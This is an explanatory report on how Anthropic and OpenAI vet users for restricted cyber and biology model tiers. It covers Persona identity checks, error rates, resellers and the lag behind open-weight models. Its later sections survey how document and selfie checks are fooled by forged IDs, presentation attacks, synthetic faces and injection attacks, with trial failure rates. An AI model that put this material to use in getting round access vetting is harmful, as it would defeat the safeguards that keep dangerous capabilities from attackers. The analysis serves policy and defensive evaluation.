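# Third-party identity checks for restricted AI capabilities and how they fail

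## How AI companies check who may use restricted capabilities

A tiered access program gives an AI company's vetted users capabilities, or weaker safeguards, that ordinary accounts do not get. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such programs, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Applicants have to show who they are, and usually also whom they work for and what they want the model for. Both companies use Persona, a verification vendor (an outside firm that runs identity checks), for part of this work. Banks have long run similar checks, called "know your customer" (KYC), to establish who a customer is before serving them.

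These programs can fail by admitting someone the company should have refused, or by refusing someone it should have admitted. Tightening a check to prevent wrongful admissions usually leads to more wrongful refusals.

### Why companies block first

Suppose a model can read a web server's source code and find a flaw that would let a stranger run commands on the machine. A defender could use that finding to write a patch, and an attacker could use it to break in. Both may type the same request, because a defender who wants to know how serious the flaw is often has to build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), which is also what the attacker wants.

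Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap, known as dual use, as the reason the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Automated classifiers screen requests and stop those that look risky. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the blocked material into two categories. Users could not unlock ransomware code or mass data theft, which have almost no defensive use, through an ordinary application. Exploits and offensive tools have a defensive use, so Anthropic blocked them by default but let defenders apply for access.

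Better filters would make some of this vetting unnecessary. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else yet had safeguards both strong and precise enough to release its most capable cyber model to everyone. And if a defender and an attacker send identical requests, no filter that reads only the request can tell them apart, so information about the person has to come from another source.

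Anthropic's current line-up is the clearest example of how much access depends on who the user is. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users, but they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For applicants who pass vetting, the main change is that a filter is removed.

Companies can rely less on identity checks if they give customers a model's results instead of access to the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches has much less room to do that. Vetting therefore matters most for people whose work requires them to prompt the model themselves.

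### The three programs in December 2026

The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's published guidance for its cyber program, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

| Program | Tier | Who may apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
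| | Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| | Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| | Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises only | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
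| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Discovery | Organisations | Literature review, data analysis, planning experiments |
| | Research | Organisations, after a further review | Frontier biological work |

Even the lowest tier of the Anthropic program includes the Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid plan can use, with loosened safeguards, a class of model that Anthropic limited to a small group of organisations in April 2026. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team reviews take longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access, the top tier, where it reviews each organisation together with the US government. Most operators of critical infrastructure belong in Defense, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits some activities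 at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

OpenAI's cyber program is now called Daybreak. Its tiers follow the categories OpenAI was already using for customers' tasks in June 2026, which were secure software development, defensive operations and authorised offensive testing. What a tier unlocks depends on the model. The Blue tier makes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and only the Red tier loosens them. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, but the stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

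Red access can allow far more than Blue. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test on sensitive requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. The general-access GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. The test measures refusals at least as much as skill, and it predates the GPT-6 models. Still, it suggests that an impostor who got Blue access in August would have gained little on the most dangerous tasks. The harm from admitting the wrong person therefore varies considerably by tier, and a single failure rate for identity checks would not show that difference.

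GPT-Rosalind is a family of OpenAI models for drug discovery and other life-science research. Organisations can apply for access, and laboratories at US universities can apply through their principal investigator under a separate academic plan, but private individuals cannot apply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions: the research must be legitimate and of clear public benefit, the organisation must have controls against misuse, and only approved users in a secure environment may use the model. When OpenAI released the sixth-generation model in October, its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) listed "trust-based access" among the safeguards, so the company treats vetting users as part of its case that the model is safe to deploy. Anthropic has a counterpart for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

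### From organisation checks to tiers

It took eighteen months to get from a single check on organisations to the present set of tiers.

- April 2025: OpenAI launched Verified Organization, a check that organisations had to pass to use its advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), each government ID could vouch for only one organisation in 90 days. Persona was already screening OpenAI's new sign-ups against sanctions lists.
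- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no plan to make that model generally available. The Cyber Verification Program dates from about the same time, with one level of access and no Mythos models.
- 16 April 2026: OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for qualified enterprise customers in the United States.
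- June 2026: OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) announced expanded access for trusted organisations. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) described this as global access, with the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk joining.
- July 2026: OpenAI began to require hardware-backed passkeys for certain high-risk accounts, as Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, reported.
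- 10 August 2026: OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers.
- 11 September 2026: GPT-Rosalind left its research preview, and eligible organisations worldwide could apply. The plan for academic laboratories followed on 15 October, with OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic replaced its single level of access with Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

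### One applicant, stage by stage

A hypothetical applicant owns a ten-person penetration-testing firm, which attacks its clients' systems with their permission to find weak points. She wants Red Team Access from Anthropic.

Her first stage is identity verification, which checks that a person is who they say they are, usually by comparing a government document with a live selfie. Persona runs it. She needs the physical document, since Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, screenshots and mobile driving licences, and she may have to take a selfie with her phone. Vendors commonly add a liveness check, which tests whether the selfie comes from a living person in front of the camera. If the photo is blurry, she can try again several times. The first pass or fail apparently comes from the vendor's system, but it isn't final. Anthropic sets the rules for the data,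 and its staff can open her record on Persona's platform to review an appeal. An individual has less recourse at OpenAI, which tells applicants that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

Anthropic next checks her affiliation with her firm. She supplies the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and Persona also handles this business check, usually called "know your business" (KYB). Passing it shows that the firm exists. To judge whether she may represent it, Anthropic relies on its own account records. Only an owner or administrator of the firm's Claude account may submit the application, and the account should use the firm's email domain if it has one. The email domain is probably better evidence than the role, because being an administrator proves control of a Claude account but little about the company named on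 it. OpenAI divides the work similarly. In OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the applicant to complete the business check, and OpenAI then makes its own decision on eligibility and suitability. For GPT-Rosalind, any authorised and verified member of an organisation can apply, but a verified owner or administrator must give the final acceptance.

The vendor has no say after this point, at least in what the two companies describe. Anthropic decides whether her purpose is acceptable, based on her account of the work and some proof that her firm does it. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other factors: whether the firm's main business is defensive, whether the capabilities might leak to someone else, whether anyone could legally compel the firm to share its access, and whether it mostly serves military, intelligence or police customers,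 in which case Anthropic is more cautious. None of this can be checked from a passport. Approval covers security work on her own firm's systems, and she needs a second approval to test her clients' systems. If she already qualifies for Defense Access, she gets that while she waits.

Anthropic also decides the next stage, login security. Her firm must attest that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in, meaning a method that a fake login page cannot capture, along with several other controls. Anthropic can enforce some of these in software by keeping access in its developer console inactive until the settings comply. For others, such as background checks on staff, it initially relies on the firm's attestation. OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to register a physical security key, which must send signed information about its model for OpenAI to verify. They must do this before they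 can begin the identity check, and a user who later switches the protection off loses access and has to verify their identity again.

The last stage, monitoring of use, continues for as long as she has access. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw her access at any time. For Mythos models, it retains data for 30 days by default. Some organisations are exempt from retention, which presumably leaves Anthropic less data to examine if something goes wrong. Monitoring and vetting can substitute for each other. With GPT-Rosalind, for example, OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, whose members have passed a more demanding review.

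### The two kinds of error

A company makes a false acceptance when it admits an applicant it should have refused, and a false rejection when it refuses one it should have admitted. Companies are more likely to hear about false rejections, because an honest applicant who is refused may complain, while a hostile one who gets in has good reason to keep quiet. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered an appeal form.

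In an invented example, 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are hostile. If the check stops 80% of the hostile applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest, it admits 10 hostile applicants and refuses about 500 legitimate ones.

| | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hostile applicants | 40 | 10 |
| 9,950 legitimate applicants | about 498 | about 9,452 |

The check refuses roughly 12 legitimate applicants for each hostile one it stops. It also reduces the share of hostile people from 1 in 200 among applicants to about 1 in 950 among users. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm a hostile user could do with the access and how much a refusal hinders a defender's work.

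The ratio of 12 wrongful refusals to each hostile applicant stopped comes mostly from how rare hostile applicants are. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants were hostile, the same check would stop 400 of them and wrongly refuse 475 other people, or about 1.2 for each hostile applicant stopped. If only 5 were hostile, it would stop 4 and wrongly refuse about 500, or 125 for each. Nobody can work out the real ratio for Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program without knowing how many applicants are hostile, and that is hard to know when those who get through stay hidden.

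A hostile applicant has a 20% chance of getting through on one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of getting through at least once is about 67%. Out of 50 hostile applicants, about 34 would get through in five attempts, compared with 10 if each had only one.

Companies still allow retries because, by the same arithmetic, a second independent attempt cuts the number of legitimate applicants rejected from about 498 to about 25, while raising the number of hostile ones admitted from 10 to 18. Most legitimate applicants who fail seem to do so for reasons a second try can fix. Anthropic, for example, advises people to retake the photo in better light or use another document. Applicants refused by the cyber program can reapply after seven days.

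But real attempts are not independent, because the cause of a failure often persists. A forged passport with the wrong typeface still has it on the fifth attempt, and an honest applicant whose only ID is a kind the vendor does not accept will fail every time. In the extreme case where 10 of the 50 hostile applicants hold a forgery that always passes and the other 40 hold one that never does, the chance of getting in is 20% after either one attempt or five. The vendor or the AI company may also link attempts by face, document or account and treat later ones more suspiciously. OpenAI's 90-day rule for Verified Organization is a simple version of this, since it stops people from using one document to verify a string of organisations.

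An attacker who learns why an attempt failed can fix that fault before trying again, which raises the chance of success. If that chance rose from 20% on the first attempt to 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on the next four, about 93% of attackers who kept trying would get in within five attempts. This gives OpenAI a good reason not to disclose why a check failed, though honest applicants are then left guessing what to fix.

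## What supporters and critics of identity checks claim

The argument over tiered access has five main positions. AI companies and some policy researchers hold that vetting gives defenders a head start. Some critics reply that each barrier creates a market for ways around it, and others that the checks take away honest users' privacy and sometimes their access. Others want governments to pursue the resellers whom companies cannot stop. A last group doubts that the checks will matter for long, because similar models will soon be available without them. Someone could accept all five positions, since they differ mostly over how large each effect is.

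### Vetting gives defenders a head start

Policy researchers call the strategy behind these programs differential access. A developer chooses who can use a model's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Supporters argue that refusing every request for an exploit delays attackers but also leaves defenders who follow the developer's rules without the tool. The attackers can still turn to open models slightly behind the best ones, steal a model or, if they work for a state, build their own.

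The strategy recommends three approaches, which become stricter as capabilities become more dangerous. Developers should promote access to low-risk capabilities by releasing them widely and helping defenders adopt them. They should manage access to riskier ones with KYC checks and detailed permissions. They should deny access by default to capabilities that would give an attacker something like the power of a state, admitting only a few users after rigorous vetting. Anthropic's arrangements roughly follow this scale. Anyone can use its general models for everyday secure coding, Defense and Red Team Access are managed, and Specialized Access comes close to denial by default.

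One proposed scheme would authorise many independent security researchers to generate exploits so they could find and fix flaws in open-source software, while the AI developer monitored their use. Anthropic's program is more cautious, since it reserves exploit development for organisations.

The companies themselves make a similar argument. In October, Anthropic argued that defenders need the most powerful tools available, even though its general models block most cyber work. Its best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, the program that gave selected organisations early access to a Mythos model. Anthropic reported that by the start of June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

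That is good evidence that vetted defenders can use a head start to find flaws, but weaker evidence that anyone is safer, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody patches it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. In October, when it launched a wider effort to support defenders, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Once attackers have a model of the same class, they can probably find many of the flaws that defenders have found but not patched. The value of the head start therefore depends on how much defenders patch before then.

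Scale is also a problem. Anthropic's June expansion added about 150 organisations to the original 50, and the company expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools. Anthropic can get to know 200 partners individually but not hundreds of thousands, so its strategy would come to depend on routine identity checks that work on strangers.

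### Each barrier creates a market for getting round it

Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studies how people in China reach American AI models that their developers do not offer there. In a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, she argued that blocking access rarely stops determined users. It makes access harder, so selling workarounds becomes profitable. Chinese internet censorship created a market for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and KYC rules created a market for forged and borrowed identities. Anthropic has added location blocks, phone checks, card requirements and, since April 2026, selfie checks for some users. According to Qian, sellers developed a way around each.

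Her most striking evidence is that resellers offered Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as 10% of what Anthropic charges. Resellers can charge so little partly because they split one subscription among many customers, and some reportedly profit from selling the customers' data. The low price therefore doesn't show that an identity check costs almost nothing to beat, but it does show that the checks had not made ordinary access scarce.

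Qian's larger claim is that a terrorist who wants help making a bioweapon faces the same barriers as a programmer in Shanghai who wants a coding assistant, and could plausibly get round them the same way. Resale also undermines the safeguards that are supposed to work after the identity check. Monitoring relies on the company being able to connect behaviour to a person, and suspension relies on a closed account shutting that person out. When a reseller forwards a request, the company sees the reseller's connection instead of the customer's, and a banned operation can be running again within hours.

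Her evidence comes from ordinary accounts, and the restricted tiers have stricter requirements. To sell Red Team Access, a reseller would need a registered firm with evidence of past security work, and nobody can produce thousands of those. Defense Access for an individual requires only a paid plan, a physical ID, perhaps a selfie, and a description of the work. The argument therefore probably applies most strongly to the lowest tier, though that tier still includes the Mythos models.

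The comparison between the programmer and the terrorist is also imperfect. A reseller needs a steady supply of accounts that last long enough to earn back their cost, while a terrorist may need only one account for a few days and may not care about the price. A company could therefore ruin the resale business and still fail to stop a terrorist.

### The checks cost honest users privacy and access

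One objection to these programs is that they collect sensitive information from honest users. An applicant gives a verification vendor a picture of a government document and often a picture of her face, which she can't change if it is stolen, as she could a password. If she passes, Anthropic will usually keep a record of her work as well. These records would be valuable to a thief, because a security team's prompts may contain its employer's source code and descriptions of unpatched flaws. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), in the trade publication LeMagIT, presents the arrangement as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer surveillance of their work and get Claude without its filters.

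Identity checks can also harm people who never wanted to use an AI model. Qian described agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for accounts that others will use. A criminal who has a recruit's face and document can later use them to open a fraudulent bank account, and the recruit may be held responsible. By this argument, a company that requires a selfie increases demand for stolen and rented faces, and its own error count doesn't include the resulting harm.

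The checks also exclude some people by mistake and others because of a rule, such as the one that keeps individuals out of Red Team Access. Even a small error rate matters at the scale Anthropic expects. If a check wrongly refused 5% of legitimate applicants, the rate in the invented example above, it would turn away 10,000 out of 200,000. Location rules exclude people too. Qian herself used Claude from mainland China through a VPN connection in Singapore, and wrote that she was grateful it had not triggered an identity check.

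Identity checks also burden honest applicants, who must hand over documents, wait for an answer and accept monitoring, while a reseller's customers avoid the company's check. In the worst case, where every hostile user goes through a reseller, the check would burden only legitimate users without stopping any hostile ones.

Companies can reply that nobody has to apply and that people who are refused can still use the general models, but this is a weak answer for a penetration tester, because those models block most of her work. A better reply is that, as long as no filter can separate attackers from defenders, a company that dropped its identity checks would probably withhold the capability from everyone rather than release it to everyone. Critics have a stronger case when they ask for a less intrusive check, such as one that accepts more kinds of document or deletes the selfie sooner.

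### Companies cannot police resellers alone

In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, published in the national security law publication Lawfare, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) argue that the US government has the tools to act against Chinese resellers of American AI models. They open with a Beijing office building where about six tenants make their living by reselling Claude, ChatGPT and other American models, to show how openly the sellers operate. The sellers advertise publicly, take payment in yuan and forward their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

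AI companies might want government help because they can close a reseller's accounts but cannot freeze its money, search its office or prosecute its suppliers. Each company also sees only its own customers, so a reseller banned by one can switch to another's models. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) addressed both problems, recommending sharing threat information and penalizing those who illicitly extract capabilities from American models. Extraction here mainly means distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

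Sceptics doubt that the tools would work. An article in Lawfare noted that in June 2026 the US government was reportedly about to put more than 100 Chinese companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Anthropic had urged lawmakers to penalise Chinese AI companies that misbehave, noting that Alibaba is listed on a New York stock exchange and answers to American regulators. The Lawfare article found action against particular companies more promising as a deterrent, but concluded that the United States lacks the leverage to change China's AI industry much. Another Lawfare article argued that blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions can only restrict what goes into that industry, and do nothing about the demand that Chinese cities create with subsidies and vouchers for computing power.

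These objections concern Chinese AI developers more than resellers. A small reseller has no stock listing to lose, but it depends on foreign accounts, phone numbers and payment cards, and American investigators may be able to reach some of its suppliers. They would have to reach many, because, as Qian found, most participants run only one or two links of the chain, and the rest survives when one operator disappears. The state has stronger powers than a company, but the operators it stops can also be replaced.

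### The gate matters only until similar capability is available without one

An attacker who can download a model comparable to the restricted one has no reason to forge a passport to pass an identity check. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run them. No company can monitor such a model's users or suspend their accounts. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

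Anthropic made a version of this argument on 2 June 2026. It predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

In July, open-weight models still appeared to be some way behind the top US models in cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave models a vulnerability and measured whether they could develop a complete exploit for it. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average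 of 76.2% for the top US models.

Moonshot introduced a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Maier (2026) explained in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed, then removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

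To measure the effect of removing security material from training, Moonshot tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, succeeded on 81.0%. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the released version is still a capable tool for attackers.

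General coding skill probably explains much of what remained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. If the ability to write exploits comes largely from general coding skill, a developer can't remove it without making the product worse.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro trailed proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objected that outsiders could not check this. AISI has since compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well and that no open-weight model had reached that level before. Mythos 5 dates from June and belongs to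 a line that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, so that level of capability was restricted to vetted customers for about five months.

Anthropic's prediction came true slightly early for one company, which is all an attacker needs. It is still unclear whether "many" companies will follow by next June.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. In July, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the leading open model.

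Meanwhile, the closed models kept improving. Neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest range. A week before the Kimi results, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved the range it then described as its hardest in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows roughly what capability a gate withholds. The argument that attackers can use substitutes therefore succeeds against gating any fixed level of capability, but a company that keeps updating its gate to cover its newest models still denies attackers the latest few months of progress.

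If approved users get a capability five months before an open model matches it, a two-day review for Defense Access uses up about 1% of that head start and a two-week Red Team review about 9%. A defender who needs two months to reverse a wrongful refusal loses 40% of it. An impostor who gets in gains at most a few months' lead over people who wait for the open model. If the gap narrows, wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals both matter less, but applicants lose just as much privacy.

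The gap could also widen. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable, in which case access restrictions on American models would provide more protection for longer. The resale market tends to narrow the gap. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a weak identity check lets in individual attackers and also helps Chinese developers train a model that later makes the check pointless. All the measurements here concern hacking, however, and the gap may be quite different in biology.

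### Where the positions part

Much of the remaining disagreement turns on five questions of fact.

- Can an applicant fool the check with a forged document or a false face? If this is cheap and reliable, attackers get the new models at the same time as defenders, and there is no head start.
- Is the verified person the one who uses the account? Qian's argument needs no forgery at all, because a real person with a real passport can pass the check and hand over the login.
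- Can a company know what an applicant intends? A penetration tester and a criminal may both have valid documents and a registered firm, and the case for vetting assumes that someone can tell them apart.
- How many legitimate users does the check turn away, and which ones? A program that mostly refuses small firms and independent researchers could lose some of the defenders it exists to help.
- What does an outside vendor add? It may recognise a face or a document that it has seen at another client, which an AI company working alone could not do, but it also becomes one more place from which a thief could steal them.

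## Can the document and selfie check be fooled?

An attacker can fool each automated test in a document and selfie check some of the time. How often depends on the vendor's software, how strictly the client has set it, and the kind of attack. In recent US government trials, the best products stopped nearly every false face shown to the camera, while some document checkers accepted more than one forgery in ten. The evidence is thinnest for injection attacks, which feed false images into the software in place of those from the camera.

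### What the software tests

A full document and selfie check combines four tests.

- The document test looks for signs that the ID is genuine. The software examines its appearance and compares the machine-readable strip or barcode with the printed text. A good enough forged document defeats this test.
- The liveness check looks for a living person, either passively, by analysing an ordinary selfie, or actively, by asking the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn her head. A presentation attack, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask, tries to defeat it.
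- The face match scores how closely the selfie resembles the portrait on the document and passes any score above a set threshold. A lookalike can defeat it, and so can a synthetic face, which AI software has generated or altered to resemble the portrait.
- Device and network signals suggest whether the images came from a real camera and whether the connection runs through a suspicious address. They are the main defence against injection attacks, which bypass the camera.

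*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes document validation, face recognition and presentation attack detection as the three core parts of a remote identity validation system. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which US federal agencies follow and private companies may adopt, also call for checks on the device and the connection.

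These tests provide limited backup for each other because each kind of fraud has to beat some of them at most. Someone who puts his own photo on a fake passport is a live person whose face matches the portrait, so the document test is almost the only thing in his way. A thief with a stolen genuine passport passes the document test but has to get past the liveness check and the face match, unless the company doesn't ask for a selfie. A hired verifier, who passes the check for someone else, doesn't need to fool any of the tests.

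### Forged documents

The most useful independent figures come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ran trials called the Remote Identity Validation Rally at a test facility in Maryland. DHS tested document checks, face matching and liveness separately, and published the results without naming the vendors. For each measure, it set a minimum standard, called a threshold, and a stricter goal.

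Document checks did poorly when DHS tested seven systems on genuine American IDs and fakes from its own investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only two systems accepted few enough fakes to meet the threshold, and one of those still accepted nearly 5.7%. Another system rejected just 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to pass as a genuine ID. Only one of the seven systems met the threshold on every measure.

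*Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), by Microblink, a company that sells document checks, reports a sample of more than 2,000 IDs from 24 states and concludes that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California, but all the IDs were American in either case. Anthropic accepts physical IDs from most countries, so its vendor has to recognise a much wider range of documents, and the trial gives little idea of how well any system does that.

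A vendor can meet NIST's guideline for document checks even if its system accepts up to 10% of fraudulent documents and rejects up to 10% of genuine ones.

A field test of age checks on adult websites found worse failures. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) examined 15 commercial providers of these checks in Europe, eight of which took identity documents as proof of age. Four of those eight accepted IDs that the researchers had chosen because they looked fake. Persona was not among the 15, and age-check providers may have less reason to be strict, since their clients mostly want a cheap, quick way to comply with the law. Still, the result shows that a company can't assume a commercial document check looks for forgery at all.

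Documents can be made harder to forge by relying on cryptography instead of appearance. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, and copying the look of a passport does not produce a valid signature. NIST's error limits apply only to systems that judge a picture of the document. Anthropic's instructions to applicants do not mention reading a chip.

### False faces in front of the camera

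Liveness checks did better than document checks in the DHS trials, but products still varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active systems and twelve passive ones. Three active systems missed few enough attacks to meet the DHS threshold, and one of those missed none. Only one passive system met the threshold, missing 1.7% of attacks.

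Paravision, which makes that passive system, said the results showed that passive checks were no longer the weaker option. This is true of its own product, which also rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, but the claim is overstated for the other eleven.

The active system that missed no attacks rejected about 6% of genuine users, a percentage point more than DHS allowed. Another active system, from Idemia Public Security, met every threshold, but it missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average.

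Lists of certified products give a more flattering picture because they leave out the products that failed, whereas DHS published the bad results along with the good. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies identity software, includes a liveness product from the British company iProov in its list, *FIDO Certified Products*. An accredited laboratory found that 0.00% of impostors' presentation attacks got past it, and there is no reason to doubt that measurement. Results are also reported selectively when vendors identify themselves after an anonymous trial. Paravision, Idemia and Shufti came forward after doing well, and none of Biometric Update's reports on the rally links a result to Persona.

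Good laboratory results can also disappear in practice, because clients can loosen the settings. In a DHS-sponsored study, Howard and colleagues tested nine passive liveness systems on images of 634 volunteers, measuring only how often the systems rejected genuine people. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1%. In office lighting, seven of the nine stayed under 3% on all three phones. That number fell to four when volunteers took their own selfies through an automated app, and to one in dim light.

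Almost everyone who uses an identity check is honest, so a company may hear mainly from people who failed in a badly lit room. It will then be tempted to lower the threshold for passing, and if it does, it will catch fewer attacks in good light too. Persona lets each client choose its own threshold, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's checks may not be equally hard to fool, even though both companies use Persona.

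### Lookalikes and synthetic faces

Face matching was the strongest part of the DHS trials. That track involved 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the systems met all the thresholds and five met the stricter goals.

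These tests are easier for the systems when the impostor is a random stranger. A thief with several stolen passports would presumably use the one whose owner looks most like him. When DHS compared people of similar demographics, the median system's error rate rose elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable results. If a system just met NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000, an elevenfold increase would raise its rate to about one in 900, so the thief would still be unlikely to succeed. Shufti said its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or one in 5,000.

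Someone making a synthetic face can design it to resemble the portrait on the document. If the result is good, the matching software correctly reports that the two faces look alike. Better matching software would not help, so another part of the system has to detect that one of the faces is artificial. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) concludes that face verification remains vulnerable to physical and digital attacks, and argues for defences that work across attack types because the type may not be known in advance.

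Software that detects synthetic images has done badly outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested existing detectors on a new set of more than 500,000 high-quality deepfake images. Each detector was scored by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. Fewer than half the detectors scored above 60%, and the worst scored 50%, the same as guessing. Ordinary processing such as JPEG compression could make detection considerably worse.

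Those detectors had only the image to work with, and a vendor's own detectors may be better. The study is also over a year old, and both the fakes and the detectors have probably improved since. Its results are still a good reason not to base an identity check on whether the face looks artificial.

### Injection and the gap in the standards

Lavermicocca and colleagues also tested injection attacks. Ten of the 15 providers they studied estimated a user's age from a selfie, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. Presentation attacks fooled five of the ten, the more successful of two kinds of injection fooled nine, and no provider resisted every attack.

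An age check is easier to fool than an identity check because any adult face will pass, whereas an identity check requires a particular person's face. Two providers in the study paired an ID with a selfie, as Persona can, and both detected the injection attempt. The sample is tiny, but these checks are the closest in the study to what AI companies use, and the result suggests that nine in ten is too pessimistic a figure for those companies.

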